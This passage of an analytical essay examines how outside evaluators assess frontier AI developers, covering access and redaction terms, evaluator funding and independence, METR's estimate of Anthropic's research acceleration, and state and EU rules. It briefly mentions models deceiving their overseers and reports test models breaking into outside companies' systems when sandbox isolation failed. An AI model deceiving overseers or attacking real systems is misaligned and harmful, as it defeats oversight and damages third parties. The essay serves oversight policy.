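| Duration | Began by October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Staff | Six | Six | A team that OpenAI must approve |
| Systems | Internal tools on a par with Anthropic's risk assessors | Code, data and checkpoints for agreed claims, models and periods | Selected models, tests and records; may ask for more |
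| Talking to employees | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, apart from the excluded categories | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Anthropic may require it in narrow categories | OpenAI may request it for confidential information | OpenAI may request it for any non-public information |
| Disputes | METR may publicly call a redaction unjustified | Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions | Goes to OpenAI's executives, then to a committee of its foundation's board |
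| Describing the limits | METR will describe its scope, access and limitations | Apollo may explain its conditions, and will list questions it could not assess | Transluce will list what it requested and what OpenAI refused |

Transluce is the most open about its terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI decides on every request for further access, and that Transluce will report how each refusal affected its conclusions. Publishing the refusals gives Transluce some influence, since a long list would make OpenAI look bad, but not control. Transluce will not be paid. It expects to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment, but the details are not final.

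Transluce has also accepted a restriction that neither Apollo nor METR has announced. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about that model. If Transluce finds that the model is deceiving OpenAI's staff, the public won't learn this from Transluce unless a released model does the same. This is awkward because Apollo expects some of the danger to come from internal use.

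### Whether OpenAI may withhold unfavourable evidence

News reports have given different impressions of Apollo's contract. Mother Jones stresses that OpenAI can withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". UA.News, relaying TechCrunch, gives the same grounds but adds that OpenAI agreed not to conceal data merely because they could be unfavourable. According to Apollo's own summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, even "evidence behind our conclusions", but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable".

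These accounts are compatible. OpenAI can withhold unfavourable evidence if it is confidential, but not because it is unfavourable. Almost everything inside an AI company is confidential, so this rule does little to stop OpenAI from withholding evidence, though it does protect Apollo's conclusions.

The terms also let OpenAI restrict material at two stages. It can withhold material from Apollo, which may then not know what it has missed. It can also show Apollo the material and then ask for its removal from the report. The second is less harmful because Apollo can take the evidence into account and tell readers how the redaction affects its conclusions, whereas an evaluator who never saw the evidence can only report the questions it could not answer.

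Nobody outside the two organisations can check OpenAI's motive for a particular redaction. Anthropic's rule for METR avoids this problem because it depends on what the information is about, not on why the company wants it removed. METR can say whether a deleted sentence falls into one of the listed categories.

### What employees may tell an evaluator

Employees know about problems that are never written down. To hear about them, an evaluator needs to be able to talk to employees privately. In October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked developers to allow this.

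Apollo has a narrower right, because its team must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it and isn't on OpenAI's approved list. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to talk to people who are not on the list. But an employee who wants to report a manager's mistake may well decide not to after learning that the company will know about the conversation.

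Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which is called an *attestation*, or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumour and from employees' misunderstandings. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two days during a training run. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's records, it can publish. If the records are outside its agreed scope, it needs OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers that it declined and how this limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

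People who share information informally may also risk their jobs. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the alleged leak was a document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing the sensitive part. He said such sharing was normal at the company. He also said OpenAI had made clear to him that a major reason for his dismissal was a memo he had sent to board members criticising its security. An OpenAI spokeswoman told *The New York Times* that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure and that the company disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

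The two accounts differ on motive, and the public evidence does not show which is right. Either way, an employee at OpenAI could reasonably conclude that sending a safety document to an outsider without permission is dangerous. One advantage of the new contracts is that their approved lists give the staff on them clear permission to talk, but the lists do not help anyone else.

### The September pledge and the November contracts

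On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators as a first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that day that OpenAI would do the same. WXPR reports that he promised "employee-like access" to internal company systems.

Transluce states plainly that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system on which its staff discuss their work. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment, and records that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final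 say on much of what the assessors investigate and set different terms for each. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, which OpenAI contests.)

OpenAI answers that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet. Its spokeswoman Gaby Raila said the company expected to "deepen these relationships over time" and to share what it learns with the industry. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they are checking. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the time allowed for responsible disclosure before publication.

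The critics are right about the pledge, because someone who can see only chosen files and talk only to chosen people does not have an employee's access. OpenAI may still have kept its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies accepted independent assessment of their safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company presents the programme as support for those commitments. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the contracts satisfy the accord, and notes that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

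He also welcomes the programme, since nothing obliged OpenAI to let anyone in. It goes well beyond what the company offered a year earlier, when OpenAI described outside testing mainly as work on early versions of a model before release. Still, both developers got less control over publication than they had wanted. CNA cites Reuters' report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The evaluators therefore had some bargaining strength, perhaps because both chief executives had already publicly promised to let them in.

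### METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Readers can trace its evidence from the company's internal records to the public report. The work began before the embedded programme and was separate from it, and Anthropic had a broader redaction right that let it remove any non-public information.

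The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. That is roughly 27 person-weeks, over seven times the maximum on-site effort of the Hugging Face inquiry. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

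METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies heavily on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Measurement | Rate since October 2025, relative to before |
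|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

At 1.9 times the old rate, twelve months of progress equal about 23 months at the old rate. The 95% interval covers only the noise in the scores. The wider range in the second row shows how much the result depends on which models and dates METR includes. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

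METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its very uncertain guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, progress without AI's help would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate, rather than 2 times. Employees using the most capable internal model estimate that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The rate of progress has risen far less than twelvefold, so either people overestimate how much AI helps them or much of the work depends on things AI doesn't speed up.

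Internal access made a clear difference to the result. Three of the models METR considered were unreleased and had finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that nothing had changed except a single jump. That argument is much harder to sustain when the internal models are included.

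METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the material was confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

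Readers can see the growth rates and argue about them, but they can't properly assess METR's finding that it saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. This finding matters most for the future. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team. Because the data is hidden, outside experts who might have read it differently can't check METR's interpretation.

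A companion review is the best evidence that the access was worth having. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), describes how the two differed. In the private report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

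The public sentence was accurate, at least as a statement of the central estimate. But it would have reassured readers, even though a gap of 0.03 is meaningless when the uncertainty is several tenths. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic allowed METR to publish that disagreement, which is some evidence that it was not using its redaction right to hide criticism.

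### Secrecy and evidence that others can check

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He wrote, "I accept that this makes it harder for others to check METR's work", but argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risk METR was assessing.

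This is a good argument for withholding some of the evidence. If a particular way of using AI agents explains most of the acceleration, publishing the proof would also reveal the method. The argument is weaker for figures that show how fast Anthropic is moving without showing why, and METR did publish several of those. Whether Anthropic drew the line in the right place depends on how much its rivals already know, which the public doesn't know and Anthropic probably doesn't either. Anthropic was also preparing to sell its shares to the public that month, so it had commercial reasons to protect its methods regardless of the effect on safety.

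The argument for redaction hardly applies to evidence of bad behaviour. A description of how a model deceived its overseers would help other companies look for the same fault in their own models, and would rarely help them train a more capable one. A developer might still need to hide the details of a security hole, but only until it has fixed the hole. A right to redact any non-public information therefore suits an assessment of research speed better than an assessment of alignment, yet Transluce accepted such a right for its alignment work at OpenAI.

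Readers may try to infer something from the redactions themselves. Suppose a fraction $u$ of the evidence is unfavourable to the company, which redacts unfavourable items with probability $a$ and favourable ones with probability $b$. The chance that a redacted item is unfavourable is

$$\frac{u\,a}{u\,a + (1-u)\,b}.$$

Suppose 20% of the evidence is unfavourable ($u = 0.2$) and the company redacts 90% of that ($a = 0.9$). If it also redacts 5% of the favourable evidence, a redacted item has an 82% chance of being unfavourable, and a sensible reader will assume that it is. If it redacts 60% of the favourable evidence, the chance falls to 27%, barely above the original 20%. A company that redacts widely for honest commercial reasons therefore makes it hard for outsiders to notice if it also redacts selectively.

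Narrow categories help because they keep $b$ low, so a redaction carries some information and the company has a reason to avoid unnecessary ones. The evaluator's right to comment on redactions helps more. METR saw what Anthropic removed and can say whether the removals were one-sided, so readers need not guess. METR and Redwood were denied that right in the July pilot at OpenAI, so readers of its public summary cannot tell whether anything important is missing.

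Even with all of this, the public still has to trust one evaluator's judgement of evidence that nobody else has seen. Another reader with full access would reduce that dependence. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could notice if the public version were misleading and press the company about it. But it is part of OpenAI's own governance, so its agreement may not reassure people who distrust OpenAI.

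Two evaluators could also examine the same material separately. If each had a 30% chance of missing a serious problem, and their errors were independent, the chance that both missed it would be 9%. Apollo and METR come close to this at OpenAI, since both look for misaligned behaviour in training. But their errors will not be fully independent, because OpenAI chooses the models and records that both see, and any file it does not share with either will be missing from both evaluations.

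## Who chooses and pays the evaluators

OpenAI chose Apollo and METR as evaluators and chose which records they see. Experts worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers, according to a Reuters report that NDTV republished. A developer's choice of evaluator matters less if the evaluator can keep operating after losing that developer's favour, which depends on who funds it.

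### Donors, clients and investors

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its first large grant came in 2024 through a funding initiative at TED, the conference organisation. METR received $17 million of a $38 million award shared with the research institute RAND, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months, according to METR's *Updates*. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small amount from advising the European AI Office.

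METR accepts no money from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free model time from them. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, counts the developers' help among METR's conflicting incentives. Donors could pay for METR's use of public models, but only the developer can give it access to an unreleased one.

Epoch AI, which makes the FrontierMath benchmark, relies heavily on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $8.5 million in April 2025 and another $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder. Such a donor has no AI model of its own to protect, but if nobody else would replace its money, it can decide how much work the evaluator does.

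Apollo Research takes the opposite view from METR. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, and that clients should generally pay the market rate until the field develops something better. In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose that can also have shareholders. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models' hacking abilities, has raised $80 million from the investors Sequoia and Redpoint. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* reports that it has about 35 staff and was valued at $450 million last year.

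Faculty could easily survive losing Anthropic as a client because it belongs to Accenture, a very large consultancy. But Accenture also has other services to sell to the companies that Faculty tests. University researchers are paid through salaries and grants, and mostly test systems that the public can use. They have the least to lose from annoying a developer, but they usually get less access than other evaluators. Companies also fund some of their work. For example, Google's charitable arm paid for part of the study that measured concentration among benchmark makers.

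| Evaluator | Form | What developers give it | Frontier developers it has worked with |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | Free model use | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Market-rate fees | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Transluce | Non-profit | Computing, devices and desks, but no fee | OpenAI |
| Irregular | Company with outside investors | Business as clients | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta |

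METR and Irregular have each worked with the four largest American developers of frontier models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) shows that OpenAI had already named METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs (Irregular's former name) among the outside testers of its o3 model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a single risk report that drew on internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

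### Choosing, renewing and buying

A developer can influence an evaluator without touching its report. It can choose a lenient evaluator to begin with. Suppose there are $n$ qualified evaluators, each would independently report a serious problem with probability $q$, and the developer can guess which ones would not. It gets a clean report unless all of them would object, so the chance of a clean report is

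$$1 - q^n.$$

If $q$ is 0.7, the chance is 30% with one evaluator, 51% with two and 76% with four. If the evaluator were chosen at random, the chance would stay at 30% however many there were. Adding evaluators therefore helps the developer as long as the developer chooses which one to use.

Real developers can't predict verdicts this well, and evaluators who look at the same evidence will often agree. A developer also gains little from a clean report by an evaluator nobody respects. OpenAI picked four evaluators that Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, called good choices. The danger is greater for a company that only needs to show it has been assessed.

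Developers can also influence evaluators by deciding whether to work with them again. Transluce plans to return to OpenAI in 2027 on terms the two have not settled, so it may be finishing its report on the company while negotiating over what it will see next. Evaluators that refuse payment still face this pressure. METR lists seven pieces of work on Anthropic's models, monitoring or risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and each needed Anthropic's agreement. METR still published its disagreement with Anthropic in November, so the prospect of more work has not obviously silenced it.

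Investors value an evaluation company partly for its access to AI developers. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* quotes Sequoia's praise for the "unprecedented access" that Irregular gets by working inside AI developers. Losing a large developer as a client would therefore reduce such a company's value as well as its fee income.

A developer can also hire the evaluator's staff. Barnes wrote that METR's growth depended on recruiting, and that fundraising limited recruiting because pay at AI companies had risen so steeply. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if it never makes an offer.

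A developer can also buy an evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. METR and Transluce are non-profits with no shares to sell, so a developer can't take them over in the ordinary way, but they could still lose their staff.

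### What the published rules cover

Evaluators and developers have both published rules on conflicts of interest.

| Organisation | Money | Shares and people |
|---|---|---|
| METR | No funding from AI companies, and no gifts from frontier companies' employees | Its founder sold her OpenAI shares |
| Apollo Research | No fee that depends on the result; no grants or investments from clients outside the contract | Staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of its evaluation |
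| OpenAI | Offers every assessor payment or free credits, never tied to the result | Cooling-off periods for embedded assessors; may screen Transluce's staff for conflicts |
| Anthropic | Wants evaluators who do not depend on it financially or operationally | Wants evaluators who hold none of its shares |

METR now refuses all donations from employees of AI companies. Barnes once described it as open to such donations, provided the donors were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding.

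Shares are the easiest tie to a developer for an evaluator to give up. Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI, sold hers to reduce any real or apparent conflict of interest. She had also signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left, which she now understands is probably unenforceable. Many of the people best qualified to evaluate a developer have worked for one, so they may have similar agreements with their former employers.

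Disclosure rules vary. METR promises to report any conflict of interest it has not been able to remove. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. But the contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) make the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator under such a contract would need permission to say how much OpenAI paid it. OpenAI can relax this rule, and has let its embedded assessors describe many of their terms.

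### When a chip maker owns the evaluator

In October Anthropic was in talks to make Hugging Face, which Nvidia has agreed to buy, one of its evaluators. Hugging Face would satisfy Anthropic's stated rules if it held no Anthropic shares and did not need Anthropic's money. Those rules guard against evaluators that depend on the developer, but do not cover cases where the developer depends on the evaluator's owner.

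Nvidia's income rises when developers train larger models, so a finding that a developer should slow down would be against its interest. It might also welcome bad news about some developers more than others, since Anthropic runs much of its work on Amazon's chips, which compete with Nvidia's, and Nvidia publishes models of its own. Any developer that buys Nvidia chips in a shortage might hesitate to quarrel publicly with an Nvidia subsidiary. Evaluators who see a developer's compute plans would also have information useful to Nvidia's sales staff.

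Hugging Face has advantages as an evaluator, including its experience with an enormous range of models. It also has a grievance against OpenAI, whose agents broke into its systems in July. If Nvidia's purchase of the company goes through, a narrow assignment unrelated to compute would avoid most of these problems. Strictly separating the evaluators from the rest of Nvidia would help with the others, but outsiders would find the separation hard to check.

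### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best experimental evidence on auditor choice comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants around its two largest cities (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required such plants to hire and pay an auditor, who measured their pollution and reported to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit one plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Even so, some auditors evidently took no readings. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000.

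The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a new arrangement, in which they drew each plant's auditor by lot and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, known as *back-checks*. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

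| | Plant chooses and pays | Random auditor, central pay, back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 240 | 233 |
| Fee per audit | about 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| False reports of meeting the standard | 29% | about 6% |
| Average pollution | baseline | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

When plants chose their own auditors, the auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. A new system, in which plants no longer made that choice, cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Firms that audited plants under both systems in the same year reported more honestly under the new one. Pollution fell most at the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

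The trial tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes support one another. A higher fee without back-checks would leave auditors free to take bribes, and back-checks without random assignment would still give auditors a reason to build a reputation for leniency. The researchers also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors.

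In Gujarat, the same auditors behaved differently depending on who had hired them. This probably applies to AI evaluators too, so honest people and rules on personal shareholdings may not be enough. Gujarat already limited how long an auditor could stay with a plant, but auditors still filed false reports.

Back-checks could also work for AI, at least for numerical results. A government tester or a university could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests, much as the engineering colleges did. If ten of the evaluator's results were false, the chance of catching at least one would be $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. The developer would have to keep the same version of the model available for the second tester.

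A pollution reading is either above or below a legal limit, but AI evaluators have no agreed limit for how willing a model may be to deceive its developer, so two careful evaluators could honestly reach different conclusions. Bias is also more likely to affect which questions an evaluator asks than the results it records, and repeating the same tests would not reveal that kind of bias.

Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, while a random draw among AI evaluators would have only a few to choose from. Its regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, so an accurate report could lead to a serious penalty. The auditors in Gujarat were demonstrably corrupt before the trial began, whereas nobody has shown that AI evaluators falsify results, so a similar reform would have less to correct.

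### One contractor's mistake in four companies' tests

Evaluators can also make mistakes, and one that serves several developers can repeat the same mistake for all of them. In the spring of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into outside companies' systems during security tests that Irregular ran. Irregular had not isolated the tests from the internet as intended. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, and said the company fixed the problem the same day.

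The four incidents at first looked like separate failures at separate companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular later confirmed that all four had the same cause and that it had told the developers in late July. Constantin argues that because the cause was one badly configured test, the incidents are about managing a supplier rather than about what models can do. That is mostly right, although the models still attacked real systems once they could reach them.

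Anthropic disclosed its incidents first, at the end of July. OpenAI and Meta followed, and Google confirmed its case in mid-September. On 7 August, when only three cases were public, Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected, as Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Its spokesperson said the investigation was ongoing. By Constantin's account, Irregular had already told Google by then. Confidentiality terms may have prevented Irregular, the only organisation that could see the whole pattern, from naming affected clients.

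Sharing an evaluator does not necessarily cause more failures, but it makes them happen at the same time. For example, if four developers share an evaluator that has a 10% chance of making a serious mistake in a given year, a single mistake could affect all four.

| | One shared evaluator | Four separate evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of developers affected | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that at least one is affected | 10% | 34% |
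| Chance that all four are affected | 10% | 0.01% |

A shared evaluator has the advantage that it can compare developers and warn all of them about its own mistake, although Irregular did so only about two months after the breaches. Four separate contractors might each have made the error without learning from the others. But a shared evaluator is also an attractive target for attackers. METR, which holds confidential information from several developers, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

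OpenAI and Anthropic have kept working with Irregular, which may be reasonable, since the fix was simple and the company has probably become more careful. Their decision also suggests that few other firms could do the work at short notice, which would make Irregular a small bottleneck. A developer can usually drop an evaluator whose findings it dislikes without hiring another, but it needs someone to test a model's hacking abilities before releasing it.

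### Other ways to pay and assign

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each frontier developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and assessors would rotate between companies after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie cite the collapse of Enron, the American energy company, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from it and overlooked signs of fraud.

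Koivula and Tlaie estimated contributions of $10 million to $50 million per company. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on chips and data centres in 2026, so it would owe about $25 million. Five such contributions would total $125 million a year, slightly below the rate at which METR alone has been raising commitments, though METR's donors may spread theirs over several years. The fund's main benefit would therefore be to change who chooses the evaluators rather than to provide more money.

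If one fund paid every evaluator, they would all depend on it for income, and control would move to its board. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, could bring together the first members and provide the first money. Unless a law required contributions, members could stop paying when a report embarrassed them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Main cost | Main weakness |
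|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | Developer | Fees, usually modest beside the developer's spending | Evaluators want to be hired again |
| Donors pay | Developer, from those the donors support | Continual fundraising | Money may stop; access still depends on the developer |
| Pooled fund | Fund's board | About $25 million a year for OpenAI | One client for the whole field |
| Random assignment | A draw | Preparing several evaluators for each kind of test | Too few qualified names |
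| Insurer pays | Insurer | Higher premiums without a good assessment | Insurers care only about losses they would have to cover |
| State pays | Agency | Public money and expert staff | Political pressure; needs legal access |

Random assignment works with any source of funding. However, it requires several evaluators to be ready to test each kind of risk, with security good enough to satisfy every developer, and some of them will sit idle. Each newly assigned evaluator also has to learn how the company works. METR already knew Anthropic well and still needed about 27 person-weeks to assess the pace of its research. Developers would object to an evaluator that had recently worked inside a competitor, which could leave only one eligible evaluator.

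Insurance has long been a reason for inspections. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, the forerunner of today's TÜV inspection bodies. An insurer that must pay for accidents wants an accurate assessment of the risk, even if its client doesn't. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI is harder to insure than boilers because one failure could cause losses in many countries at once. They argue that insurers would need clear liability laws first. No premium could cover a catastrophe larger than the insurer's capital, so insurers would have little reason to pay for evaluations of the worst risks.

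A state can hire evaluators without owning a laboratory, as the European AI Office does when it pays METR for advice. It can also afford to keep several ready. But in Gujarat the regulator thought the auditors' reports so unreliable that it barely read them, so a state would need its own experts to judge the evaluators' work. It might also go easy on a developer that it regards as a national champion. An evaluator with donors, a government grant and a small public contract, as METR has, is harder to pressure than one that depends entirely on one source of money.

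## Laws, government testers and official auditors

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and Apollo sees the models that OpenAI agreed to show it. A legislature can instead require developers to accept an examiner, decide what the examiner may see, and attach a penalty to bad findings. By early December 2026, the European Union and several American states had adopted some of these measures, and a bill in Congress contained most of them.

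The table covers the same five questions for each regime. The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, has two rows because it would create two kinds of examination.

| Regime | Who must be examined | Who picks the examiner | Who writes the standard | Who sees the full report | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models that pose systemic risk | The developer; the European Commission for its own evaluations | EU law, a code of practice and each developer's own framework | The Commission | The Commission |
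| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody; companies volunteer | The company | State law, or standards the state recognises | The company | The company, or a customer that insisted on the audit |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | Large developers, with outside audits only in Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The statute and each developer's own framework | The developer; the state gets incident reports | The state's attorney general |
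| White House Accord | Companies that signed, voluntarily | The company | The company, within the accord's general terms | Whoever the company allows | The company |
| FRONTIER Act, audit | Large developers | The developer | The developer, above a federal minimum | The developer, and probably the Commerce Department | Federal and state attorneys general |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | The very largest developers | The developer, from a list of licensed bodies | The verifier, with the Commerce Department's approval | The developer and the Commerce Department at the same time | The Secretary of Commerce; attorneys general |

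### Europe's regulator

Of these regimes, only the EU's is already in force, binds developers and is enforced by a body that can examine a model itself. Developers whose models pose systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission, the EU's executive, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

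A signatory writes its own safety framework and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The signatory should normally also bring in independent evaluators of its choice. It may do without them if the model is no riskier than one it has already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Because so few evaluators exist, a developer could use the second exception quite often.

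The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model through an interface or to its source code. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike any evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI, an expert appointed by the Commission does not need the developer's goodwill.

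### American states

California has created official AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 covers "independent verification organisations", which will assess AI systems and models. According to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, it creates a voluntary framework that starts on 1 January under the state's Government Operations Agency. The agency will require these organisations to have suitable expertise and stay independent of the companies they assess, and will set up working groups to help identify safety standards.

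As McNerney first proposed it in 2025, SB 813 would have given developers with a certificate a defence against lawsuits over harm their models caused. That protection does not appear in his office's summary of the enacted law, so a developer would now seek an assessment to reassure customers or because a later statute required one.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute. A future law could therefore require audits without defining an auditor. LegiList's *AB 1405*, which also summarises an earlier version, describes a ban on auditors auditing any company that employed them in the previous 12 months. The ban would cover a developer's former staff for a year, but not a consultancy that hopes to sell the developer other services.

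From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, but not to hire an outside examiner. Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed in spring 2026, goes further by adding audits from 2028. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes critics of federal legislation who want to protect such state laws. One complained that Congress would replace "a state floor with a federal ceiling".

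States already face federal pressure over their AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force whose only job is to challenge them. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced it with a weaker, notice-based law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may have been enough to bring about the change, even though the federal government had not established that it could block the original law. Colorado's legislators also had their own doubts about that law.

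### The accord and the federal bill

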